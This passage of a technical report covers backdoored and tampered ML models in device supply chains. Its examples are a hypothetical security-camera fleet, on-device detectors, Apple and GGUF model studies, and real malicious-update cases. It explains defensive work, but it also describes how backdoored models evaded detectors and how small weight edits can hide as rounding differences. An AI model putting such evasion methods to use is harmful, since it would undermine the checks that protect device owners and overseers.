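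STRIP also did badly on object detectors, which many security cameras need. These models mark the position of each object instead of giving one answer for the whole picture. *Test-Time Backdoor Detection for Object Detection Models* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested a backdoor that makes objects vanish from the output. STRIP's AUC was 0.503, no better than guessing. A backdoor detection method from *Detecting Backdoors During the Inference Stage Based on Corruption Robustness Consistency* (2023), which needs only the model's final answers, scored 0.592.

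Their own method, TRACE, scored 0.880. It looks for two side effects of a backdoor. A trigger that creates a false person gets nearly the same confidence on any background, while confidence in real objects varies. A trigger that hides a person also suppresses detection of other objects near it. TRACE therefore blends the picture with different backgrounds and then pastes small stop signs into it at many positions. Detectors normally recognize a stop sign anywhere, so a sharp drop in recognition in one area suggests a hidden trigger.

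The researchers then trained backdoored models to evade TRACE. In one setting, TRACE's AUC on the vanishing attack fell to 0.576, while the trigger still worked 75.2% of the time. Zhang and colleagues emphasize that evasion weakens the attack, but that success rate might still be enough for an attacker.

### Watching the model's internal values

Other detectors learn what clean pictures look like inside the model. *CLEANN* (Javaheripi, Samragh and colleagues, 2020) describes one built for small devices. It stores a dictionary of typical patterns and tries to rebuild each new input from a few of them. The error is small for clean inputs and large for inputs with a trigger. CLEANN does this for small patches of the picture and again for the activations near the end of the network. It then removes the unusual parts, so the model can often recover the right answer.

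CLEANN reduced the attack's success rate on traffic signs with a square trigger from 99.4% to zero without lowering accuracy on clean images, and the model classified 94.7% of the triggered signs correctly. When the trigger was a watermark across pictures of faces, CLEANN blocked the attack, but the model identified only 41% of the faces correctly because the watermark covered much of each face. The experiments used two early kinds of attack and did not include an attacker who had trained the model to evade CLEANN.

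The user can choose a limit on false alarms. If a single patch has a probability *q* of causing a false alarm and the picture has *K*² patches, the method bounds the rate for the whole picture by

1 − (1 − *q*)^(*K*²)

For 64 patches and a limit of 1%, *q* has to be about 0.016%. The bound assumes that new clean pictures resemble those used to build the dictionary. This assumption fails when a camera installed in autumn records its first snowfall.

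Some methods need several triggered pictures before they work well. *Kill it with FIRE* (2026) describes a defence that corrects the model's activations along directions associated with the backdoor. Without the defence, the model classified 5.3% of pictures with a BadNets trigger correctly. With it, accuracy on these pictures was 22.6% at the first position in a stream of pictures and 86.2% at the tenth. A burglar visits most homes once, so a single camera might never reach the tenth picture. The company could share the learned correction among cameras, though the experiment did not test this.

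### Asking a second model

A second model can check the first if the two don't share a backdoor. Running the second model permanently on the camera would work like the shadow running described earlier, with the same need for memory. The company could instead recheck a sample of pictures on a server. Even an identical copy of the model might help there against an attack such as *HAMLOCK* (2025), because the server would lack the malicious chip that completes the backdoor.

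Checking for backdoors can take less computation in language models that use speculative decoding, where a small model drafts the next few words and a large one accepts or rejects them to speed up text generation. *SpecGuard* (2026) reuses this process to look for backdoors without an extra model run for each request. Because it monitors the model's output, it can also respond to triggers in retrieved documents or system instructions, which filters on the user's words miss. The saving doesn't carry over to a person-detection model, which generates no text.

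The camera's other sensors can also help detect a backdoor. For example, if an infrared sensor detects a warm, moving body but the model outputs "no person", the camera can save the picture for checking, although most of these pictures will show dogs and cats.

### Speed and memory

Published timings often come from hardware far more powerful than a cheap camera. *Februus* (2019), for example, describes a method that removes a suspected trigger from each picture before the picture reaches the model, and reports the method's speed on a desktop graphics card. *Fast and Lightweight Backdoor Detection via Head Random Probing* (2026) includes a test on a Raspberry Pi, but its method scans the model rather than each picture.

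| Method | Hardware | Reported time or speed |
|---|---|---|
| STRIP with 10 mixtures | Server graphics card | 6.1 ms per picture, on top of the model's 4.6 ms |
| Februus | Desktop graphics card | Up to 30 ms per picture |
| CLEANN | Jetson TX2, processor only | 11 pictures per second |
| Head random probing | Raspberry Pi 5 | 83 ms per model |

The Jetson TX2 is a small computer for robots and similar machines, so CLEANN's result is the closest to a run-time test on an edge device. The TX2 is still much more powerful than a microcontroller. CLEANN's two dictionaries for traffic signs contain about 84,000 numbers, which at 32 bits each would take up about 335 kilobytes, two thirds of the size of the company's whole camera model.

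If the camera needs a fifth of a second to run its model, STRIP with ten mixtures adds two seconds to each picture. The camera could send an alert for "person" immediately and check only the "no person" answers. With its designers' settings, TRACE uses 30 backgrounds and 50 rounds of pasted signs, which would take 16 seconds at one model run for each.

The model scan is fast enough to run after every update. In a test with triggers designed to evade detection, it found 87 of 88 backdoored models and wrongly flagged 3 of 88 clean ones. But all one million cameras install the same file, so they would get much the same result, and the company would learn as much by scanning the file once before release. A scan on the device makes more sense when each camera personalizes its model or the owner doesn't trust the manufacturer.

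### Ten million false alarms a day

A false-alarm rate of 1% sounds low, but a fleet produces a very large number of inferences (single uses of the model on one input). If each camera runs its model on 1,000 pictures a day, the fleet processes one billion. The detector then raises

1,000,000 × 1,000 × 0.01 = 10,000,000

false alarms a day, or ten per camera. If the rare trigger from the rollout example appears at ten cameras a day and the detector catches every one, about one alarm in a million is real. At ten seconds per picture, the company would need about 3,500 people working eight hours a day to look at them all. If the cameras sent the alarms to their owners instead, most owners would soon switch the detector off.

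To get down to 100 false alarms a day, the company needs a false-alarm rate of one in ten million. By the rule of three, it would have to test 30 million clean pictures without a false alarm to be 95% confident of that rate. Some of the STRIP tests had no false alarms among 2,000 clean pictures when the researchers placed the threshold between the two groups. That result is compatible with a true rate of up to 0.15%, which would mean 1.5 million false alarms a day for this fleet.

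Requiring several alarms in a row reduces false alarms less than multiplying their probabilities would suggest. A garden statue that causes a false alarm in one picture will probably cause another in the next.

### Pooling reports from many cameras

Instead of investigating every alarm, the company can collect daily counts and look for groups of cameras with more alarms than usual. A group of 10,000 cameras produces an average of 100,000 false alarms a day. If the alarms are independent, the daily count typically varies by about 316, so an increase of 1% (1,000 alarms) would be noticeable. Over the whole fleet, the count varies by about 3,200, and ten alarms about a jacket would be too few to notice.

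| What the company compares | What an unusual difference might show | A harmless explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | A fault that arrived with version 8 | Different customers received version 8 first |
| Region | Attackers active in one city | Snow, or a local festival |
| Time | A date trigger | A public holiday |
| Predicted class | Too many "no person" answers | Fewer visitors in winter |

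Comparing versions is most useful when the company has a random holdback group. Each extra comparison adds another chance of a false alarm. With two versions, 50 regions, 24 hours and two answers, the company makes 4,800 comparisons a day. If each has a 1% false-alarm rate, the company can expect about 48 false alarms a day.

A rare trigger becomes easier to find if the company groups alarms by what the pictures contain. Suppose each camera sends a short code describing the flagged picture, and software sorts the codes into a million groups of similar pictures. The day's ten million false alarms would then average ten per group. Ten jacket alarms would raise one group to about 20, but about 3,450 other groups would reach at least 20 that day by chance. After a week, an ordinary group would have about 70 alarms, with a standard deviation of about eight, so the jacket group would stand out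 clearly with about 140.

Real alarms would not spread out so evenly. Alarms from a popular garden ornament could form their own group, and different views of the jacket might fall into several groups. Counting the cameras in each group instead of the alarms would partly correct for this, because a statue that causes hundreds of alarms stands in front of only one camera.

### Limits on what cameras can send

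Raghuwanshi and colleagues list better privacy and less wireless traffic among the benefits of running a model on the device. A detector that uploads pictures reduces both benefits. At 20 kilobytes per picture, the fleet would send 20 terabytes a day if it uploaded every picture and 200 gigabytes if it uploaded only the flagged ones. Sending 200 bytes of hourly counts per camera instead would total 200 megabytes.

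Counts can still reveal private information. An hourly count of people at a front door shows when a family is away. The company could use secure aggregation, so that it sees only the total for a large group of cameras, or have each camera add random noise to its count before sending it.

Suppose each camera adds noise of about 20 to a daily count that averages ten. Nobody could learn much about one home from its report. Across a million cameras, the noise in the total would be about 20,000, so a 1% rise, or 100,000 alarms, would still be visible. The ten jacket alarms would be even harder to find. The codes that could expose them carry more information about individual pictures, so a company looking for rare triggers has to ask owners for more data.

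### Why drift monitoring finds broad faults

Many companies already watch for concept drift by comparing a model's recent inputs and answers with earlier ones. Suppose that each of a million cameras in a fleet sees 20 people a day. If a fault in fog makes the cameras miss 5% of them, the daily total of 20 million detections falls by a million. If a backdoor triggered by a jacket removes only ten detections, the change would be hard to notice in the total, which varies far more on a public holiday.

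The monitor usually has no correct answers to compare the model's outputs with either. A camera records its answer, "no person", but not whether someone was there. Wingarz and colleagues note that targeted poisoning can sharply reduce recall for the chosen class (the share of its real examples that the model finds) while overall performance stays stable. The jacket backdoor barely changes even the recall for "person", because nearly everyone the cameras record wears something else.

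Drift monitoring could detect a date trigger that silences all the cameras at once. It would also help detect a backdoor that affects a whole class, such as parcels, if the company counts each class separately.

### Which cameras run the bad model

Once the company knows that a model is bad, it has to find the devices that run it. Its server's download records are a poor guide, because a camera may download an update and fail to install it. Remote attestation gives better evidence:

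1. The server sends the camera a new random number.
2. Protected software on the camera hashes the model image and settings that it has loaded.
3. A key locked inside the chip signs the hashes together with the random number.
4. The server checks the signature and looks up the hashes in its list of releases.

The random number prevents an attacker from reusing an old report. The result is only as reliable as the software that calculates the hashes, and a cheap camera may have no protected key.

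The report also describes only one moment, and an attacker who can alter memory might change the weights after the camera has loaded them. *HASHTAG* (2021) tests a way to catch this by checking hashes of selected layers while the model runs. For one small image model on a Jetson TX2, it detected all the tested changes, used 0.5 to 2.1 kilobytes of storage, and added at most 0.03% to the running time. Neither check would reveal a backdoor already in version 8 when the company signed it.

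Attestation tells the company where version 8 is, but not which other models have the same problem. For that, it needs an inventory of its models, datasets and versions, often called a machine learning bill of materials. A simple one for the camera might look like this:

| Version | Starting weights | New training pictures | Later uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Public base model | Set 1 | |
| 6 | Version 5 | Set 2 | |
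| 7 | Version 6 | Set 3 | |
| 8 | Version 7 | Set 4 | Labelled pictures for the doorbell model |

If the poisoned pictures were in set 2, versions 6, 7 and 8 and the doorbell model are all suspect. A full inventory would also list the hashes of each file, the training software, the converter and the image built for each type of camera. The company has to fill it in while it builds the models, because two years later nobody may remember which version labelled which pictures.

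### A recall in the camera example

On day 1, an owner complains that the camera missed a burglar and sends the recording. Support staff receive about 2,000 complaints about missed people every day, but one staff member remembers a jacket like the burglar's from the week before. An engineer runs version 8 on the recording and gets "no person". When she covers the jacket's pattern, the output changes to "person".

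On day 2, the engineers paste the pattern onto 1,000 other pictures of people. Versions 6, 7 and 8 miss nearly all of them, while version 5 misses about 50, its normal error rate. This result agrees with the inventory, which shows that set 2 was introduced in version 6. The company stops distributing version 8 and sends a signed settings file that makes cameras alert owners to any movement. Owners get many unnecessary alerts, but the jacket no longer prevents an alert.

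On day 3, the company reissues the weights of version 5 as version 9. Version 5 missed people at night, so the cameras keep sending movement alerts after dark while the engineers remove the poisoned pictures and train version 10 from version 5.

The company now tracks each camera until it has evidence that the bad model is gone. The figures are invented.

| Status | Day 4 | Day 33 |
|---|---|---|
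| Attested on version 9, with no bad copy left | 900,000 | 972,000 |
| Attested on version 9, but the spare copy is still bad | 30,000 | 1,000 |
| Installation failed | 10,000 | 2,000 |
| No contact | 60,000 | 25,000 |

The spare copy needs its own line because a camera that has just updated from version 8 to version 9 could return to version 8 after a failed restart. The company counts the removal as complete only when the camera has overwritten that copy and raised its minimum version to 9.

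Cameras without a connection need different treatment. Some are still in warehouses with version 8 installed at the factory, and the server can require them to update before their first use. Others are at sites with no internet access, where an installer has to bring version 9 on a memory card and take back a signed report. The company could have built the cameras to stop using a model that hasn't been renewed for 90 days, but then a long network failure would leave a building without detection.

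The company writes to the registered owners of the remaining cameras, some of whom have sold them or thrown them away. The server cannot distinguish a discarded camera from one that still runs version 8 offline. The 25,000 cameras therefore stay on the list as unconfirmed, and any that reconnects must install version 9 before the server accepts anything else from it.

Once the company knows the trigger, it can also look for earlier victims. It can send cameras a small program that searches their stored recordings for the jacket and notifies the owner directly, without uploading any pictures.

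## Observations of shipped models and public repositories

The camera company could manage its recall because it kept an inventory of its models and its cameras could report which version they ran. Researchers have examined real phones, apps and public model collections to see how models reach devices, how often products share a file and which checks are missing. Their measurements can show that a tampered model would reach devices, but not that one has, because the researchers did not search the models' weights for hidden triggers.

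### Models in Apple's operating systems

Apple's devices run many small models in the background, for example to sort text messages or predict when to finish charging the battery. In *Harvesting Apple's Orchard*, Agyemang, Asante and colleagues (2026) collected 1,137 files containing such models or their weights from six operating-system images and two devices, an old iPhone and a virtual one run as software on a computer. Some of these files are copies of the same model from different systems, so there are fewer than 1,137 distinct models. The virtual iPhone alone had 320 model files.

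The models run on Core ML, Apple's software for using models on a device. They reach the device by three routes:

- System image. The model is part of the signed operating system and changes only when the operating system does.
- Trial assets. Apple packages variants of a model separately from the operating system, so that it can compare them.
- On-demand downloads. The device fetches the model separately and stores it outside the system volume, the part of storage that holds the operating system.

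The last two routes resemble the camera company's update service, because they can deliver a new model without new system software.

Some settings are also stored outside the model file. The filter for US English text messages labels a message as promotional only if the model's score reaches 0.85. That threshold is in its own file beside the model and needs the same protection as the camera's alert threshold.

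### The same file on several products

All 22 models found on the iPad in one of Core ML's formats were byte-for-byte identical to the iPhone versions. Of 100 compiled models in the Apple TV software, 51 were identical to copies from the other systems and another 33 had matching descriptions. Some files also persisted across iOS versions, with four of the six text-message filter files on the old iPhone (iOS 16.7) identical to files on the virtual iPhone (iOS 26.1).

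Agyemang and colleagues conclude that a defect or a poisoned file would affect every platform that uses the same bytes. When they inserted invisible characters into 20 text messages, the Indian English filter changed its answer on 13 of them, and three copies of the filter from different systems gave identical outputs. This was an ordinary weakness to adversarial examples, with no sign that anyone had tampered with the model, but copies of a backdoored file would share the backdoor in the same way.

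Some customers have different models, however. The US English filter has a different design from the Indian English and Brazilian Portuguese filters, so a backdoor in its weights would not automatically appear in the other two.

### A 16-byte edit on a jailbroken device

Eleven of the 1,137 files have a setting that lets software on the device retrain the model. They are copies of only three models. One determines whether to group events or show the most recent one, another predicts streaming bandwidth, and the third predicts whether someone will use a widget.

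The researchers overwrote four weights (16 bytes) in the first of these models with extreme values on the virtual iPhone. The model then changed its answer on seven of eight test inputs, and the eighth became a tie. A 64-byte edit to the widget model changed its answer on every test input. The device loaded both altered models, and the researchers found no hash or signature check on the weights in the code they inspected.

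The researchers' edit was small, but it replaced about 8% of the weight file, which has only 208 bytes. It affected nearly every answer, so an ordinary accuracy test would probably catch it.

The edit also required far more access than most attackers have. The researchers had jailbroken the virtual iPhone, removing Apple's restrictions so that they could run software with full administrator rights (root access). An ordinary iPhone can't write to its sealed system volume while running, and it checks the seal at startup. On the jailbroken device, one command made the volume writable, but restarting restored the seal and the original predictions. An attacker who controlled the startup process could make such a change permanent, but one with only root access on an ordinary iPhone couldn't alter these files.

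The researchers sent test inputs directly to the edited models and did not observe an iPhone feature acting on a changed answer. They also edited only models on the system volume. The seal doesn't protect on-demand downloads, which are stored elsewhere, and the experiment doesn't show whether another check protects them.

Agyemang and colleagues recommend hashing each model file when the device loads it, which would have caught all their edits. An attacker who controls the startup process might be able to disable that check too. The researchers reported a crash and two leaks of internal information to Apple, but not the missing check, because exploiting it requires root access. Apple reproduced the crash but declined all three reports, saying the findings did not cross a security boundary.

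The study also assumes that Apple's system images and signed downloads are authentic. It leaves out malicious insiders, compromised converters and poisoned models delivered through Apple's own channels. A hash check on the device would not help in those cases.

### Rebuilding 198 quantized models

Many people who run a language model on their own computer download a version that someone else has quantized. The model's developer may have signed the original weights, but that signature doesn't cover the quantized file. In principle, a user could repeat the conversion and compare the result with the downloaded file, as people already do with ordinary software. Tests by the Linux distribution Debian reproduce more than 96% of its packages exactly.

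Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, examined whether outsiders could do the same with models in the GGUF format. In August 2026, they took the 200 most-downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face, excluded two that had no GGUF weights, and checked one file from each of the others. To repeat a conversion exactly, an outsider needs:

- the weights before quantization
- the recipe, which sets how many bits each part of the model gets
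- the calibration file, if the publisher used one, which records how much each weight matters on sample text
- the other contents of the file, such as the rules for splitting text into pieces
- the build environment, meaning the release of the conversion program, the compiler and its settings, and the type of processor

None of the 198 repositories recorded the build environment, partly because the GGUF format has no field for it. Nineteen model cards (publishers' descriptions of their models) gave the version of the conversion program, but none named the compiler or the processor.

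The other sources were easier to get. For 148 repositories, an outsider could obtain the original weights and any calibration file. This count is generous because a public base model qualifies as the source even if the publisher fine-tuned it before conversion. If the repository itself must contain the unquantized weights, the count falls to 111.

The result of zero measures record-keeping. Some of these files can still be rebuilt by guessing the missing settings, as Liu and Tsai did with three of the 198.

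### How compiler settings change the file

Many processors can calculate *a* × *b* + *c* in a single step and round only the final result. Otherwise, they round after the multiplication and again after the addition. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and calculates 1.11 × 1.11 − 1.23. It gets 0.0021 in one step but 0 in two, because it rounds 1.2321 to 1.23 before subtracting.

The compiler determines which method the conversion program uses. The program divides the weights into small blocks and looks for the step size that gives each block the smallest rounding error. If two step sizes are almost equally good, a tiny difference in the calculation can change which one the program chooses, so that it stores different numbers for the same weights.

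Liu and Tsai converted one model on two computers, one with an Arm processor and one with an x86 processor, the type in most PCs. With the usual compiler settings, the files differed in three of the four formats they tried. When they turned off the single-step calculation, the files matched in all four. In the one format they tested for quality, this change raised perplexity from 10.744 to 10.750, which is within the test's margin of error.

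### A trial with eight files

The researchers then tried to rebuild published files from four repositories, all by the same publisher. Each repository had a 4-bit and an 8-bit version of a model, along with the unquantized weights and the calibration file. They compared the weights in each file and ignored its descriptive data.

| Information used | Files matched on x86 | Files matched on Arm |
|---|---|---|
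| Model card, unquantized weights and calibration file | 1 of 8 | 1 of 8 |
| The same, with the exact recipe | 7 of 8 | 2 of 8 |
| The same, with single-step calculation turned off | 7 of 8 | 5 of 8 |

The recipe mattered because the publisher had stored some parts of the models with more bits than the standard setting uses. The model cards named only the standard setting. The compiler setting made no difference on the x86 computer, where the program did not use single-step calculation anyway.

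The file that failed on both computers came from an older release of the conversion program, which adapts to the processor it is compiled on. The researchers tried six combinations of computer, compiler and settings, and the best reproduced 170 of the file's 339 tables of weights. Two more files failed on Arm because the processors encoded blocks of zeros differently, although the values were the same.

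Publishers also have to supply the calibration file itself. For one model, Liu and Tsai recalculated the file from the same sample text, and none of its 186 sets of values exactly matched the original. The differences were tiny, but using the new file changed 141 of the model's 335 tables.

Given these results, the camera company would have to save the converter's release, compiler settings and calibration data with each model image if it plans to repeat the conversion on a second machine. Otherwise, the two files might differ for harmless reasons. Saving these is easier for the company than for an outsider because it controls its own build server. But Liu and Tsai tested only one conversion program for language models, so the company would need to find out which settings matter in its own converter.

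### Small edits that look like rounding

If conversions without tampering can produce different files, a user can't treat every difference as a sign of tampering. Liu and Tsai therefore looked for statistical signs that would distinguish tampering from ordinary differences. In a model with 1.5 billion weights, an attacker could change about 2 million weights by one rounding step each before the changes stood out from ordinary differences between computers.

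Those changes were spread at random, and a careful attacker needs fewer. The researchers edited the stored values for a single word, keeping each change small enough that none of their statistical tests detected it. On two of three prompts, the model then gave the word they had chosen, for example completing "the opposite of hot is" with "hot". An exact comparison would catch this edit, if converting the model without tampering always produces the same file.

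### A faithful copy of a malicious model

Rebuilding a converted model from its source weights and comparing the bytes exposes a dishonest converter, such as one that rounds selected weights the wrong way to create a backdoor. It doesn't detect an attacker who prepares the source weights so that normal quantization activates a backdoor, because an honest conversion then produces the same backdoored file every time. A match therefore shows only that nobody altered the model during conversion.

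Liu and Tsai propose that converters sign a list of all their inputs as well as the finished file, so that independent testers can repeat the work and publish the results. The testers would still have to trust the original weights and the calibration file. The list shows which calibration file the converter used, but not whether it was harmless.

### Models inside mobile apps

Developers often put a model file inside an app, where anyone who downloads the app may be able to copy it. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (2026), a review of attacks on such models, cites an analysis that examined more than 200,000 Android apps and extracted 16,500 models. In a 2021 survey by Sun and colleagues, cited in *NeuroDeX* (2025), 41% of apps with machine learning did not protect their models. Researchers could still extract models from 66% of the apps that did. By these figures, about 80% of the apps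 exposed their models, although the survey is five years old.

A burglar who copies the camera company's model can study it and build a backdoored version, but to replace the original, he still has to get that version past the signature check or into the company's pipeline. Extraction can also help people inspect models. According to *Protecting On-Device AI Inference*, a tool called REOM converted 92.6% of 244 real models from TensorFlow Lite into a format that researchers can analyse more easily, which could make backdoor scanners usable on more shipped models.

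*Stealthy Backdoor Attack to Real-world Models in Android Apps* (2025) explains that several apps may contain the same model, because many developers take one from TensorFlow Hub, Google's public collection, and use it directly or fine-tune it. A backdoor in a popular base model could therefore reach the customers of unrelated companies.

### Unsafe file formats on public hubs

Counts of file formats on Hugging Face depend on which models researchers include. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025), a study of about 2 million models, found that 6.6% of those released with weights used safetensors, a format that holds no executable code. *PickleBall* (2025) covered only repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month. Pickle files, which can run code when loaded, were still common in those repositories, and their monthly downloads were increasing.

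*DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides the most recent count, covering 10,023 repositories that appeared between July 2025 and June 2026 and had more than 1,000 downloads a month. Of these, 929 (9.3%) contained pickle files. One such file had 7.2 million downloads a month, and the publishers included OpenAI, NVIDIA and IBM. The lower share may mean that developers of newer projects prefer other formats, but the studies chose their samples too differently to establish a trend.

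### Malicious files found by scanning

Hugging Face scans uploaded files for dangerous code, and in 2025 Digregorio and colleagues described it as the only major hub with built-in scanners. Its labels are a poor measure of the number of attacks. Of the 8,859 pickle files with scan results in the sample from Qin and colleagues, 2,998 were labeled "caution" and 21 were labeled "unsafe". The researchers treated all 21 as harmless in their later tests. PickleScan, one of the tools that Hugging Face uses, wrongly flagged 177 of 706 harmless files, including those 21.

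In *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do*, Ali and Case (2026) describe a system that loads each model, runs it on an artificial input and records the system calls it makes, such as those that open a network connection. They scanned 145,000 models uploaded to three hubs between 25 March and 5 May 2026 and found 41 malicious ones, all on Hugging Face. One opened a remote connection to the victim's command line. It had been online for three days and had 108 downloads when they detected it.

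The table compares this with the count by Casey and colleagues from the report's first section and with an earlier scan by Zhao and colleagues, which Ali and Case cite.

| Scan | Models | Malicious models | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Casey and colleagues | 12,973 | 14 | 1 in 930 |
| Zhao and colleagues | More than 705,000 | 91 | 1 in 7,700 |
| Ali and Case | 145,000 | 41 | 1 in 3,500 |

These rates don't show whether attacks are becoming more common, because Casey and colleagues started with the most-downloaded repositories in March 2024, while Ali and Case scanned new uploads. Scanners also differ in which files they flag as malicious. Of the 41 malicious files that Ali and Case found, four other scanners detected 29%, 56%, 80% and 93%. The 41 don't include any malicious files that Ali and Case's own system missed.

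All three scans looked for harmful code, so the backdoor in the camera model's weights would pass unnoticed.

Counting backdoors in model weights would be much harder. A detector that wrongly flagged 10% of clean models would produce about 14,500 false alarms in a scan of 145,000 models.

### Flagged models in other people's software

A malicious or unsafe file on a hub does little harm if nobody uses it. In *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026) searched public code on GitHub for the names of 16,977 Hugging Face models that the security company Protect AI had flagged by January 2026. They found 3,757 of the models (22.1%) in 5,040 projects.

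A flag doesn't prove an attack, because some flagged models just use a format that can run code. The flagged model that appeared most often in the search was a test model from Hugging Face itself. Protect AI's backdoor category covers hidden changes to a model's structure, such as an added operation that reacts to a trigger, but not backdoors that training has spread through ordinary weights.

The study also shows how a problem can pass from a base model to its descendants. One flagged model, a sentiment classifier, had more than 655,000 downloads, and other developers had fine-tuned it into 24 new models. Only four had switched to safetensors. The others kept the older format, and scans of several produced warnings. The researchers did not test whether any hidden behaviour in the weights had survived the fine-tuning.

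Nguyen and colleagues analysed 1,156 Python files from 817 projects to see how developers load flagged models. None of the recurring code patterns they found included a check of a model's origin. Some developers had turned on a setting that allows a downloaded model to run its own code. Their method looks for common patterns, so it could miss a check that only a few projects use or one in a separate download script.

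### Signatures on public hubs

The evidence on model signing is mostly researchers' descriptions of common practice, which are weaker evidence than a count of signed models. In 2025, Gan and Ghodsi wrote that existing machine learning systems had no way to verify where their models and datasets came from. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* adds that open hubs rarely sign a complete release, because developers treat templates and settings as files they can keep changing.

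Some large publishers have started to sign their models. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) reports that NVIDIA signs the models in its public catalogue using the OpenSSF format, but that operators have to set up their own process to check the signatures on downloaded models. Some servers have software that adds this check automatically, and Red Hat includes it in one of its products. A camera maker that takes its base model from NVIDIA's catalogue can therefore confirm who signed it if its engineers add the check to their pipeline.

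## Case reports of updates that carried malicious or faulty content

Case reports cover updates that reached people's devices, whereas the scans of public repositories also counted harmful files that no one had installed. There seems to be no public report of a manufacturer's own update service delivering a backdoored weight file. A short search of the web and the news found a hypothetical attack, a near miss, and many cases in which updates delivered malicious code.

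### Attacks that stopped short of a device

*How Robot AI Model Poisoning Turns Firmware Supply Chain Attacks*, by the vehicle security company VicOne, describes a hypothetical attack based on a real flaw in the protection of a robot's firmware packages. Attackers can obtain the encryption keys and build a firmware image that passes the integrity checks, and that image could include a backdoored model. VicOne also cites a 2025 experiment in which ordinary objects, such as a coffee mug, triggered backdoors in robot models up to 97% of the time. Researchers have therefore demonstrated the main parts of such an attack separately, but an attacker would still need a way to get the image into the manufacturer's update channel.

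The near miss involved container images, which package a program with everything it needs to run. Trend Micro's *Silent Sabotage* reports that some unprotected servers for storing these images held smart-city models, including some for face recognition. An independent researcher had found more than 4,000 such servers and uploaded harmless images to most of them. An attacker could have uploaded an altered model in the same way, but Trend Micro believes the problem was discovered before anyone exploited it.

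The lack of a confirmed case is weak evidence that no such attack has happened. If there had been ten attacks, each with a 5% chance of becoming public, the chance of hearing about none of them would be 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. If each had a 50% chance, it would be about 0.1%. The true chance of an attack becoming public is probably low, because backdoors rarely show up in tests or ordinary use.

Attackers also have a good reason to target code rather than model weights, because malicious code can steal passwords or take over a device, while a backdoor in the camera model can only change its answers. Attacks on weights may therefore be rare as well as hard to notice.

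### Signed updates aimed at a few recipients

SolarWinds sells Orion, a program that organizations use to manage their networks. Attackers broke into the company's build system and installed malware that waited for an Orion build to start, swapped one source file for a malicious version, and restored the original afterward. SolarWinds signed the resulting build without knowing about the change and began releasing it in March 2020.

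SolarWinds estimated that up to 18,000 customers had installed an affected version of its Orion software. The malicious code stayed inactive for up to two weeks, then sent the attackers information about the victim's network so they could choose their targets. In 2021, the White House said the attackers had compromised about 100 companies and nine federal agencies.

In the 2018 attack known as ShadowHammer, attackers placed a malicious version of ASUS's update program on the computer maker's own update servers, with a valid ASUS signature. The Russian security company Kaspersky found that 57,000 of its users had installed the program and estimated that more than a million people had installed it overall. The program compared each computer's network hardware address with a built-in list of about 600 and downloaded more malicious code only if it found a match.

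The address list worked much like a backdoor's trigger. If an attacker used such a list to target 600 of the company's million cameras, a random canary group of 10,000 would contain about six of them. The company would have to notice something wrong with those six while the rest behaved normally.

Requiring several signatures would probably not have stopped the SolarWinds attack, because nobody at the company knew about the swapped file. Comparing the build with a second one made on a separate machine could have exposed the swap.

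### Malware built into phones and tablets

Attackers can also get into a device's software before the device is sold. The best-known example is Triada, which Maruccia, in *Researchers uncover firmware-level backdoor installed on several Android tablet brands*, calls a trojan pre-installed on inexpensive Android devices. Google explained in 2019 that some phone makers had sent their system software to an outside developer to add features Android didn't include, such as face unlock, and that the developer had returned it with Triada inside. By 2018, the antivirus company Doctor Web had found Triada on more than 40 phone models.

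The camera company would take the same risk if it sent its software to a contractor to add a face-recognition model and then signed whatever the contractor returned.

While investigating Triada, Kaspersky found Keenadu, a backdoor in the firmware of tablets from Alldocube and other brands. According to The Hacker News' *Keenadu Firmware Backdoor Infects Android Tablets via Signed OTA Updates* (2026), the compromise happened during the firmware build, and the infected files had valid signatures. In several instances, the infected firmware reached tablets in an over-the-air update. Keenadu is one of the closest known matches to the camera example, but the attackers hid code in a system library rather than a backdoor in a model.

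Keenadu also has features that would help it get through testing and a staged rollout. It shuts down if the device uses Chinese and is in a Chinese time zone. Its control server sends no further malicious code for the first two and a half months, well after a four-day rollout would have ended.

Kaspersky's data showed that 13,715 users had encountered Keenadu or one of its modules. This figure doesn't measure how many people received Keenadu in an update, because one of the modules also appeared in ordinary apps. The figure also probably excludes many tablets that don't run Kaspersky's software. Maruccia reports that Kaspersky couldn't determine exactly where Keenadu entered the supply chain.

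### A manufacturer accused of building the backdoor

Google has accused the manufacturer Videostrong of deliberately building a backdoor into its products. Business Standard's *Explained* reports that more than 1.3 million set-top boxes became part of a botnet, a network of infected devices under remote control. According to Google, Videostrong sold access to criminals, who used the boxes for advertising fraud and to route their own internet traffic through other people's home connections.

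Some of the boxes had passed Google's Android certification. Google acknowledged that Videostrong had exploited a gap in the tests by installing the malicious code after a device's first boot. In a statement quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Certified Android TV manufacturer put unauthorized backdoor in 1.3 million set-top boxes*, Google said it did not believe a rogue insider or a development mistake was responsible, and it cut ties with Videostrong.

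Signatures, version rules and two-person approval do not protect a customer from the manufacturer itself. A camera buyer would need an independent test of the installed model, repeated after updates, because the manufacturer could send a clean model to the test laboratory and a backdoored one to customers.

### An updater that installed new apps on car head units

Attackers can also get in through the update program itself. Help Net Security's *Android car head units infected with proxy botnet malware* (2026) describes malware on aftermarket head units, the screens that control a car's navigation and entertainment. The units ran firmware from DoFun, a Chinese supplier. DoFun's legitimate updater, TWCore, downloaded apps specified by a server, and one setting allowed it to install apps that had never been on the device.

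The malware contacted its operators every 90 minutes and could relay their internet traffic through the head unit. Kaspersky found seven versions of one component, which suggests the operation had been running for some time. DoFun says it has closed the security gap.

VicOne's *How BADBOX-Linked Malware Turned Automotive Head Units into Proxy Nodes* found that the updater used the same built-in credentials on every device, and that the attackers used the updater's own installation commands, so they didn't need an unknown software flaw. The updater was signed by the system, but this didn't make its instructions trustworthy. A camera that accepts only files listed in a manifest signed with an offline key would reject such an instruction, even if it came from the company's real server.

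### Compromised tools for building models

Attackers have also compromised software that engineers use to build and run models. Ultralytics publishes a popular Python package for training object detectors, which a camera company could use. In December 2024, attackers exploited a flaw in the project's automated build system and added a cryptocurrency miner to two releases. After the project removed them, the attackers used a stolen access token to publish two more malicious releases.

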